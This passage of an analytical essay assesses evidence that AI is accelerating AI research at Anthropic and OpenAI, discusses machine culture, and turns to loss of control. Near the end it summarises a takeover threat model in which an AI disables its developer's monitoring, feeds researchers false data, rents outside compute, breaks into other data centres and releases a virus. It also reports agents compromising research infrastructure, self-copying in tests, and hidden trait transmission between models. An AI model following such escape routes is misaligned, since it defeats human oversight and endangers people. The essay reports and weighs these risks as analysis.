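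A standard like this can exaggerate a change. Suppose Claude could do 45% of a typical task in March and 55% in August. That is a modest gain in ability, but many tasks would have passed the halfway mark, so the share of tasks that Claude "leads" would have jumped.

Two data points also fit very different curves:

| Curve through 1% in March and 26% in August | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
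| Linear (5 points a month) | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 100% | end of September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Exponential (doubling about once a month) | mid-September 2026 | mid-October 2026 |

The exponential curve would have passed 100% before the end of October. METR staff who worked at Anthropic until 29 October estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is far from fully automated research. The other two curves remain possible, but neither would establish an explosion, because a share cannot exceed 100%. An explosion would have to show up in the speed of research and the ability of the models.

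Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the 26% figure, also covers how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these numbers. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. These older figures do not extend the series, because full delegation is a stricter standard than high-level supervision.

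AI reportedly writes most of Anthropic's code. The share is 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and over 90% according to The Decoder. The State of AI reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day between April and June 2026 as in 2024. If these figures describe the same code and AI writes 90% of it, engineers still write four-fifths as much code themselves as they did in 2024. Most of the AI-written code would then be additional, rather than a replacement for code that people used to write. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure the quantity of work and not its quality.

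OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, the company's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on them at customer prices. Use grew very fast, but these figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total hours as one that spends them finding a better training method.

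### How much faster the research goes

Randomised trials are the best way to measure how much AI speeds up work, and METR has run two with programmers. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. METR warned that the trial design had become less reliable because many developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger.

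The change from slower to probably faster is consistent with a feedback loop, but equally consistent with any steady improvement in the tools. The trials also involved ordinary software, and the tools are now out of date. The trials' most lasting result is that people judge their own speed badly. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey for this reason. The 50% productivity gain that Anthropic employees reported in the earlier survey deserves the same caution.

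Counts of finished work can overstate how much automation speeds up research. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such counts because the tasks that machines do worst take up a growing share of researchers' time. The Next Web reports that Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck.

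The same thing is happening in other sciences. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, which would make them about 1.2 times as fast in a forty-hour week. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. AI research has an advantage because many of its tests run on computers, but the tests still need computing time and somebody has to judge the results.

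If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research, AI would also have to speed up much of the work that people still lead.

AI may have nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research by the summer of 2026. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and thought it plausible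 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How fast the models improve

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is the length of task it can complete about half the time. Understanding AI explains that length means the time a human programmer needs, which METR measured by hiring programmers. For example, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes a person about eight hours. GPT-2, from 2019, could manage tasks of about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, tasks of about three hours. This 5,400-fold increase is equivalent to one doubling roughly every six months.

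The doubling time seems to have shrunk. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying that it fell from about seven months to about four, which would make the growth faster than exponential. But in the examples that accompany the claim, the doubling time lengthens. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours about a year after that. The task length doubled about every 2.7 months in the first interval and about every four in the second. Three models from one company are too few to overturn the longer trend, but they show how much the estimated doubling time depends on which models are compared.

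The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and the next table starts from that figure. Its linear row adds 10.5 hours a year, the gain between the last two models above. Its last row assumes each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Growth from 16 hours | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.5 hours | 37 hours |
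| Doubling every seven months | 52 hours | 172 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Doublings that shorten, starting at four months | about 170 hours | about 6,600 hours |

The last curve reaches infinity after 40 months. One year from the start, it is only about a third higher than the ordinary exponential, a difference well within the uncertainty of such measurements.

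METR's tests may not be able to follow the trend that far. METR gave the figure as "at least" 16 hours because the model was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, according to a METR passage quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By November the problem had reached the title of METR's quarterly update, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. Evaluators are thus losing precision at the point where they need it to tell the curves apart.

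The Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed upper limit, but it needs benchmarks that are hard enough. The research group Epoch AI builds it using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. As with chess ratings, equal gains in points multiply the odds of success by equal factors, so linear growth on this index can correspond to exponential growth on another measure. From September 2024 the best score rose steadily, by about 14 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and above the trend, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. One record above the trend is weak evidence of acceleration, although the near tie makes it less likely that the score was a fluke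 of one model.

The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

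Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the acceleration is not real. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make the higher figure more accurate.

An acceleration in capability is evidence of the loop only if AI caused it. The obvious rival explanation is that computing power began growing faster. Steady growth, such as the fourfold annual rise in Anthropic's spending on computing power given in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, would produce only steady progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace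 of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

The cause of the upward bend in the index may have changed over time. Anthropic had already noticed the bend when it assessed Mythos Preview, and it credited human research at that time, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR likewise thinks that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. A model's index score reflects the work that went into building it, so if the model is a better AI researcher, the effect appears only in the next generation's score.

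Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment concerns well-specified tasks, on which progress may be faster than on vaguer ones.

Even if the 1.9 figure is right, it describes a single speedup, like the one a company gets from adopting a good tool. An intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep rising as the models improved. To illustrate, the next table applies METR's estimate to Epoch AI's index.

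| Pace after the November 2026 record of 174 | Record after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Back to 14 points a year | 188 | 202 |
| 1.9 times as fast, and steady | 201 | 227 |
| 1.9 times as fast, with another such rise after a year | 201 | 251 |

Until late 2027 or 2028, it would be hard to tell a lasting acceleration from a one-time increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues put the feedback well below the strength needed for lasting acceleration. The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that the feedback loop has begun and is probably speeding up AI research, but may still be too weak to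 sustain an intelligence explosion.

### The decisions people still make

OpenAI states that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its data on its coding agents are consistent with this. The company sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Every kind of work grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

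The amount of output is a poor measure of influence, though. Writing a program may take thousands of lines, while choosing between two experiments takes one sentence. Also, a researcher who nearly always accepts an agent's suggestion is still formally the one making the decision.

How often people step in is more informative. In the six months to July, researchers intervened at least once in just over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If this share fell as tasks got longer, that would be one sign that people were dropping out of the work.

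Competition could push people out of AI research before AI systems are ready to replace them. When human review slows research, the easiest way to go faster is to review less. A professor whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed in 2025 expected companies to try to remove people "by all means" once they became the bottleneck.

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of possible hacking abilities, and computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI could still stop its machines and decide what they worked on, but restricting Astra mostly moved the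 research to other models, which received about 85% of the computing power that Astra-class experiments lost.

### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. He wrote that experiments designed to produce it made small gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that human researchers had conceived every major advance in the design of AI models from 2023 to 2025. He concluded that people controlled every stage and that belief in an imminent intelligence explosion distracted the public from harms such as surveillance and the concentration of economic power.

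None of the figures from Anthropic or OpenAI describes a system that improves itself without people, and OpenAI's researchers still choose the direction of the research. But the claim that humans control every stage now needs a qualification, because machines carry out a growing number of tasks with little supervision between the points where people choose the goals and where they can stop the work.

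El Louadi's evidence on growth was weak even in 2025. One of his graphs shows AI performance improving smoothly, with no sign of acceleration, but he calculated that line from the growth in computing power and a fixed rule for how much computing power improves a model. Neither input measures improvements in algorithms, so they could not have changed the line's shape. A smooth curve would not rule out an explosion either, since hyperbolic growth is also smooth.

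A second graph compares research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The gains had to shrink as scores neared the maximum of 100%, so the rise in spending is better evidence of diminishing returns. METR's assessment suggests that progress at Anthropic has sped up by more than the growth of its computing power can explain. This counts against simple diminishing returns, but the evidence comes from one company over one year.

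The sixty years are weak evidence either way, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research, so nobody could have observed the self-improvement loop even if it works. The test began only when machines could do a substantial part of the research.

### Why the same figures support opposite forecasts

More data may not settle the disagreement soon. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025. The participants tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off early, and they often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. The report describes four:

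- In an explosion, machines take over more and more of the work, research goes ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times faster, and human involvement falls towards zero.
- In a fizzle, machines also take over the work, but each gain in research yields too little to produce the next, and capabilities level off.
- Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks, machines take over some activities and the others hold back the whole.
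- In an expanding pie, research may go very fast, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% fits all four scenarios. So does a doubling of pace, because even the fizzle and the bottleneck allow a large gain before progress levels off. OpenAI's finding that agents do little high-level planning seems to fit a bottleneck, but planning might also be the last task to be automated in an explosion.

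Each side can also explain away evidence against it. Someone who expects rapid progress can treat a weakness, such as clumsiness with a mouse and keyboard, as a software problem that engineers will soon fix. Someone who expects slow progress can say that each newly automated task was unusually easy to describe and grade. They can say this of METR's finding, since it concerns well-specified tasks.

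AI researchers disagree along similar lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

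The figure of 20 out of 25 does not come from a representative sample of the profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who worry about the subject were probably more likely to accept. The split between companies and universities could arise because company researchers see unreleased systems, or because they work among colleagues who believe in what they are building. The interviews cannot separate these two explanations.

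Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. The public would then see less of the evidence as it became more important.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly machines progress from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. The figures for 2026 mostly concern engineering and experiments. When their report appeared, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, and they warn that signs of progress on those may not appear until shortly before full automation.

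## The idea of a machine culture that outgrows human culture

Anthropic and OpenAI run large numbers of agents, which do a growing part of the companies' work. Together, the agents can get a lot done even if none is much cleverer than the engineers it works with. Some versions of the singularity hypothesis start from this idea and describe a population of machines that surpasses humans by learning from one another and passing on what they learn. There may never be one machine that is far more capable than the rest.

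The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 3* defines culture as information that affects individuals' behavior and that they acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation and similar means. Culture is cumulative when each generation inherits knowledge and practices from the last and adds to them. A machine superculture would be a cumulative culture that machines pass to one another without human intermediaries and that grows faster than human culture.

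A superculture need not contain a superintelligence. No single person knows how to build an airliner from raw materials, but thousands of people together can build one. A population of machines could likewise know far more than any of its members. A superculture also differs from a human culture that relies heavily on machines. When a chemist searches a database, asks a chatbot to suggest a reaction and publishes the result, machines store and carry most of the information, but people decide what is worth keeping and teach it to the next chemists. If people stopped doing this work, human culture would stop growing, however many machines it used, while a superculture would continue to grow.

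### From Turing's talk to Hanson's economy

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, forecast that thinking machines would take control, partly because they would not die and would be able to "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He compared the outcome to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and readers have since wondered how serious he was.

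Both of Turing's reasons concern culture more than intelligence. When a human expert dies, any knowledge they have not taught or written down is lost, and each new student needs about twenty years to reach the edge of what is known. Machines that kept and exchanged their knowledge could get ahead of people without thinking any better. Turing did not explain how machines would go from exchanging knowledge to taking control.

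In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) made a similar idea part of a theory of inheritance. He wrote that humans have a biological heredity, carried in DNA, and a cultural one, passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. Culture changes much faster than genes and already holds far more information. It has always needed living people to sustain it, but fully intelligent robots would allow it to continue without them. Moravec had earlier predicted in *Mind Children* that culture would then pass directly from each generation of machines to a more capable one, and that the human race would be "swept away by the tide of cultural change".

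*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gives a more detailed picture, in which people on Earth stay in charge for a long time. Only humans can vote, and they tax fully automated companies, live on the proceeds, and build corporate law into the machines' characters. The superculture develops in space, among companies that no longer have owners and humans who have turned themselves into machines. These beings trade inventions, skills and whole personalities, and their neighbours are likely to absorb any that fail to keep up. In Moravec's scenario, Earth depends on built-in laws and a planetary defence for protection from them.

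Moravec expected robots to work their way up through the abilities of reptiles, mammals and monkeys before they could reason like people. Instead, language models trained on written culture could discuss most of what people have put into words while robots still struggled in an ordinary kitchen. Moravec also observed that machines do a growing share of the work of maintaining culture, and he inferred that they would one day do all of it. That doesn't follow, because the share could keep growing while people remained necessary for an essential step, such as mining the metals for chips, and the culture would then still depend on them.

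In the commentary that distinguished speed explosions from intelligence explosions, Marcus Hutter also considered a society of minds living inside computers, where copying would be so easy that a single copy might matter little. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that ability comes mostly from a huge stock of small, specialised pieces of knowledge, which spread between firms and countries through trade and imitation. A project that cut itself off would lose access to most of that stock, so he thought no single AI system was likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to improve its own basic design could gain more from doing so than from trade, and that systems with different designs might be unable to use one another's knowledge.

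So far, the near tie between the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 fits Hanson's view better. However, Hanson's argument offers less reassurance about people than about rival AI projects. If the machines in every project learned from all the others, no project would pull far ahead, but humans could still fall behind all of them.

### A model of how culture accumulates

A simple model of cultural growth by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich bears on how fast a machine culture could grow. Henrich built it to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool after rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), they had only about 24 when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had also lost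 the ability to make bone tools, which go back at least 18,000 years on the island but disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich suggested that the islanders had too few people to learn from.

In the model, N people try to learn a skill by copying whoever does it best. Copying is hard, so the typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount α. Learners also differ from one another, with a spread of β, and a few do better than the expert through luck or experiment. The next generation copies the best of them. The average change per generation is

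change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The best of N learners is ahead of the average by β ln N. A typical copy of that person's skill falls short by α, but the average copy falls short by only α − 0.577β, because the distribution Henrich assumed has a long tail of unusually good results. Average skill therefore rises only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 12,400 learners if α is ten times β. Henrich put the number of effective learners in Tasmania at around 800. With that number, any skill for which α/β is above about 7.3 would slowly be lost, though simpler skills could still improve, as Tasmanian stone tools did.

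The next table sets α at 10 and β at 1.

| Learners | Change in skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 800 | −2.7 |
| 12,400 | 0 |
| 1 million | +4.4 |
| 1 billion | +11.3 |
| 1 trillion | +18.2 |

Applying this to machines is only an illustration, since Henrich was writing about people and nobody has measured α or β for AI systems. Still, it shows that adding learners might achieve little by itself. Going from a million learners to a billion makes each generation's gain about 2.6 times as large. Shorter generations help far more. If a generation is the three months it takes to train a leading model, a million learners would gain about 350 points in twenty years, while a trillion learners who completed one generation in the same twenty years would gain 18.

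Nothing in the equation speeds up by itself, because the gain does not depend on how skilled the learners already are. With N, α and β fixed, skill rises in a straight line. If the number of learners doubled every generation, each gain would exceed the last by 0.69β, and skill would eventually grow roughly with the square of time, which is well short of exponential growth. To produce an explosion, the skills that the machines gained would have to keep shortening the generations or keep improving the learning. (As with chess ratings, how much a straight line means depends on the scale.)

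The logarithm applies when everybody is trying to learn the same skill. Suppose instead that the million learners split into thirty groups of about 33,000, each with its own skill. Each group gains about 1 point per generation, so the thirty skills together gain about 30 points, compared with 4.4 when all million learners work on one skill. Ten million learners could keep three hundred skills improving at that pace. Total progress therefore rises in proportion to the number of machines, as it does in the economists' model of research when researchers do not duplicate one another's work. A large machine population could broaden its knowledge quickly while its best performance in any one skill improved much more slowly.

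When copies are exact, α and β in Henrich's model are both zero, so skill neither falls nor rises. But machines could separate copying from experimenting in a way people cannot. They could copy the best program exactly, let each copy try one change, and keep whichever change works best. That would bring α close to zero and leave β as large as their experiments allowed. In the example, cutting α from 10 to zero has the same effect as multiplying the number of learners by 22,000, and a single machine would then be enough for skill to rise. The advantage depends on a reliable way to tell which copy is best.

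Archaeologists dispute the model's account of how people learn. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) reports evidence that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and finds no grounds for assuming that any ancient population simply copied its best performer. In simulations where learners copy only their parents, or copy whatever is most common, the link between population size and skill disappears. Henrich had found that some learning from parents slowed cultural change without moving the threshold. However, his result requires that people copy the best performer at least some of the time. Defenders of the link replied that critics had tested it on well-connected populations without measuring the connections.

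This dispute matters less for machines, because a company that tests its models and installs the best one everywhere behaves much more like Henrich's learners than any band of hunters did. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports a different objection that does apply to machines, which is that Henrich's result may depend on the lopsided distribution of skill he chose. If skills followed an ordinary bell curve, the number of learners would matter even less. The best of a billion learners would then have a lead over the average only about a quarter larger than the best of a million would.

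### Clever sailors

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) uses research on cumulative culture to argue that people have less to fear from a singularity than many think. He expects machines to become much more intelligent than people this century, but he doubts that this would give them control over humanity's fate. People who think it would assume that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, while Levy thinks humans dominate it mostly because of their culture.

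His evidence comes partly from capable explorers who could not work out in a season what local people had learned over many generations. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships became stuck in the ice near King William Island, an Arctic area that the Netsilik Inuit considered rich in resources, and every member of the expedition died. About half a century later Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. In 1861 Burke and Wills tried to live on cakes made from the nardoo plant, as local Aboriginal people did. They had watched people grind the seeds but didn't notice that people roasted the seeds first, and this mistake probably hastened the explorers' deaths.

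Levy also cites an experiment in which adults used a rake with its teeth down to pull in sweets. After watching them, chimpanzees turned the rake over, which works better, while children tended to copy the inefficient method. Levy takes this readiness to imitate as a sign that picking up local practice has usually been more useful to humans than working things out alone.

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a related argument that an intelligence explosion was implausible. He held that most human intelligence resides outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. No individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and he thought only civilization as a whole might do so. He saw no reason to expect a single AI system to do what no single person can. He added that science already improves its own tools, but in his view its progress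 is roughly linear because problems get harder and coordination gets more difficult.

Both arguments count strongly against a lone machine thinking its way to dominance without access to what people know, but nobody is building such a machine. Companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls these models "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". A model trained on the ethnographies is in a better position than the British crews were.

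Levy foresees that machines might read everything, but he answers that knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so machines would have to keep adding to it. A culture may also contain skills that nobody has written down, like the roasting that Burke and Wills missed. Both points are fair, but these limits would last only until machines start doing experiments and recording the results for one another. Levy sees no obstacle in principle to machines having a cumulative culture, and he thinks they might even improve on the human kind, for example by simulating many cultural variants and adopting the best.

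Chollet's argument has the same limit. If intelligence resides in civilization, then a civilization of machines could have a great deal of it.

### Whether machines would still need people

Levy accepts that machines could acquire culture, so his optimism rests mainly on his claim that they would have reason to keep people around. Groups think better when their members disagree, because people find faults more easily in other people's theories than in their own. Like-minded groups tend to drift towards more extreme versions of their existing beliefs. Machines could try to simulate human variety, but Levy suggests that using real people might be more efficient. He also expects people to benefit from the machines' discoveries, because innovations have often spread even between hostile groups.

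Copying strengthens his point about diversity, because a million copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. If a group averages its members' judgements and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, adding members never makes the group more accurate than 1/ρ independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are about as good as ten independent judges, and with 0.5 they are about as good as two. Shared memory could make this worse, since an error that one copy stores could mislead all the others.

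However, different companies could reduce this problem by training models on different data, and developers could give copies of one model different experiences or instruct them to attack one another's conclusions. These measures do not remove every shared blind spot, but they take few resources. People may also be less independent of machines than Levy supposes, because models learn many human errors from human writing. He concedes that machines might find a simulated diversity that serves them better than real diversity.

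Even if human diversity stayed valuable, it would not keep people in control. Plant breeders preserve the wild relatives of wheat as small samples in cold storage because their genes may be useful some day. Levy argues that people would need good conditions and up-to-date knowledge to be useful in research. This is a reason for machines to treat some people well, but it does not give those people any power to correct the machines. All machines would also share the benefit of keeping humans, while only some would give up land or energy for them, so each might leave the job to others.

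Evans and colleagues, all from a Google research team, are more hopeful. They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, later trillions, and they think the usual image of the singularity as one giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. Earlier leaps, they argue, came from new ways of connecting minds, including language, writing, law and bureaucracy. An AI agent facing a hard problem can already make copies of itself, give each a part of the work and combine the results. In earlier research, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that something similar happens inside single models. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce something like a debate between several points of view as they work, and prompting them to do this more improved their reasoning.

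Evans and colleagues conclude that people should put as much effort into designing institutions for agents as into designing the agents. They want institutions like courts and markets, with defined roles and AI systems that check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software.

The history given by Evans and colleagues supports the claim that intelligence can grow through social organisation, but it is less reassuring about the human role. They mention a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy, and they say the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. People in a society of trillions of agents might be in the same position, each doing a small job in a system that none of them understood or could redirect. Evans and colleagues write that humans remain in the loop, but this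 is a design they recommend, and their account of how intelligence grows does not guarantee it.

### Experiments with groups of AI systems

No experiment has yet shown a population of AI agents building up knowledge over many generations without people, though several have reproduced part of the process.

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, randomly paired agents each picked a name from the same list and earned points if their choices matched. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no information that it belonged to a larger group. The groups still settled on a common name. Some groups favoured particular names even though single agents had shown no such preference, and a minority committed to a new name could sometimes switch the whole group to it. Language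 models can therefore form conventions among themselves, but any name in this game worked as well as another, so agreeing on one added no knowledge.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in 2025 that models can also pass on traits that a person reading the data would not notice. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. After training on those numbers, a second model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Undesirable behaviour spread in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, because it depends on their starting with nearly the same internal settings. People who hope to supervise a machine culture by reading what the machines write could easily miss this kind of transmission. However, the second model only acquired a tendency and did not become more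 capable.

Copying can also destroy knowledge. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next version on text written by the first, and so on. Rare facts and phrases tended to disappear first, and the later versions deteriorated badly. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. This resembles the losses in Henrich's model, except that nobody picked out the best text for the next version to learn from. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in each round.

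Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed later in 2024 that the decline depends on throwing old data away. In a simple mathematical case, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last, but never rises above about 1.64 times its first value if each generation's data is added to the existing stock. Developers usually keep their old data, so the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues produced is avoidable in practice. Keeping old data only stops knowledge from decaying, however, and something must also separate better output from worse for knowledge to grow.

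Outside the laboratory, the best-known case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Evans and colleagues call such platforms "embryonic glimpses" of a society of agents. David Holtz of Columbia Business School studied its first three and a half days, when about 6,000 agents posted. More than nine in ten comments received no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of a few widely repeated texts. People were also heavily involved. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents and that the site did not check whether a poster was really an AI. The agents mostly did not engage with one another during the days Holtz studied, but that period is too short to show what such a network could become.

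The closest thing to machines accumulating knowledge by themselves is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. In 2017 it learned Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. A new version replaced the best one so far only if it won at least 55% of the games between them, so each version built on what the last had learned. Within three days it could beat, by 100 games to none, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But these were successive versions of one program rather than a population, and the rules of Go made it possible to tell immediately and without error which version was better. Machines building up their own knowledge of medicine or metallurgy would have to test it on patients and in furnaces, which can take months or years.

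## From superintelligence to loss of control

AlphaGo Zero was far better at Go than any human, but DeepMind could still have switched it off at any time. It was a long way from superintelligence, and an intelligence explosion would produce much more capable machines. Even so, people would lose control only if those machines could escape correction and had some reason to do so. Thorstad notes that defenders of the singularity hypothesis expect very different results from the same growth. Machines might copy every living person into digital form if all goes well, or make humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will" if all goes badly.

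The best-known argument for the bad outcome comes from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. It adds five premises to the explosion:

1. Greater intelligence brings greater power.
2. One system, or a coalition of systems, gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.
3. Its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, differ from what people want.
4. It seeks resources and resists correction as a means to those goals.
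5. People cannot fix the problem in time.

The speed and extent of an intelligence explosion affect how much power a system could gain, how far it could get ahead of its rivals and how long people would have to respond. We can infer much less from them about what the system would aim for.

### Turning intelligence into power

In "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to solve robotics soon after they appear and to transform other fields within years. He thinks this would probably bring a decisive military advantage.

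But such plans also require construction and deliveries, and a faster mind would still have to wait for them. A more intelligent mind might find a plan that needs less construction, but it would still need materials and somebody to move them.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) sketches how a system might get round this. The system first disables the monitoring at the company that built it and feeds the researchers false data. It then acquires cryptocurrency and rents computers elsewhere, so that closing one data centre no longer stops it. Next it breaks into the data centres of other AI companies. Finally it builds robots to maintain its hardware and power supply, and releases a virus that makes a coordinated shutdown less likely.

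According to Lermen, AI systems have already done the early steps separately, including copying themselves to new servers in controlled tests. The later steps are much more speculative. Lermen assumes that the system could take over whole data centres without being detected, and accepts that current models lack some of the abilities needed to automate the robot supply chain. Until a system had those robots, it would depend on people to run power stations and replace broken parts.

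A superintelligent system might not need robots if it could get people to cooperate. Rulers and generals rarely build or fight themselves, and a system with money could hire contractors who did not know what they were working for. But people can stop cooperating when they find out, so a system that relied on them would have to stay hidden or become so useful that nobody dared to switch it off. Intelligence would therefore probably bring power, but after a delay in which people could act if they noticed the danger.

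### How a small lead could become decisive

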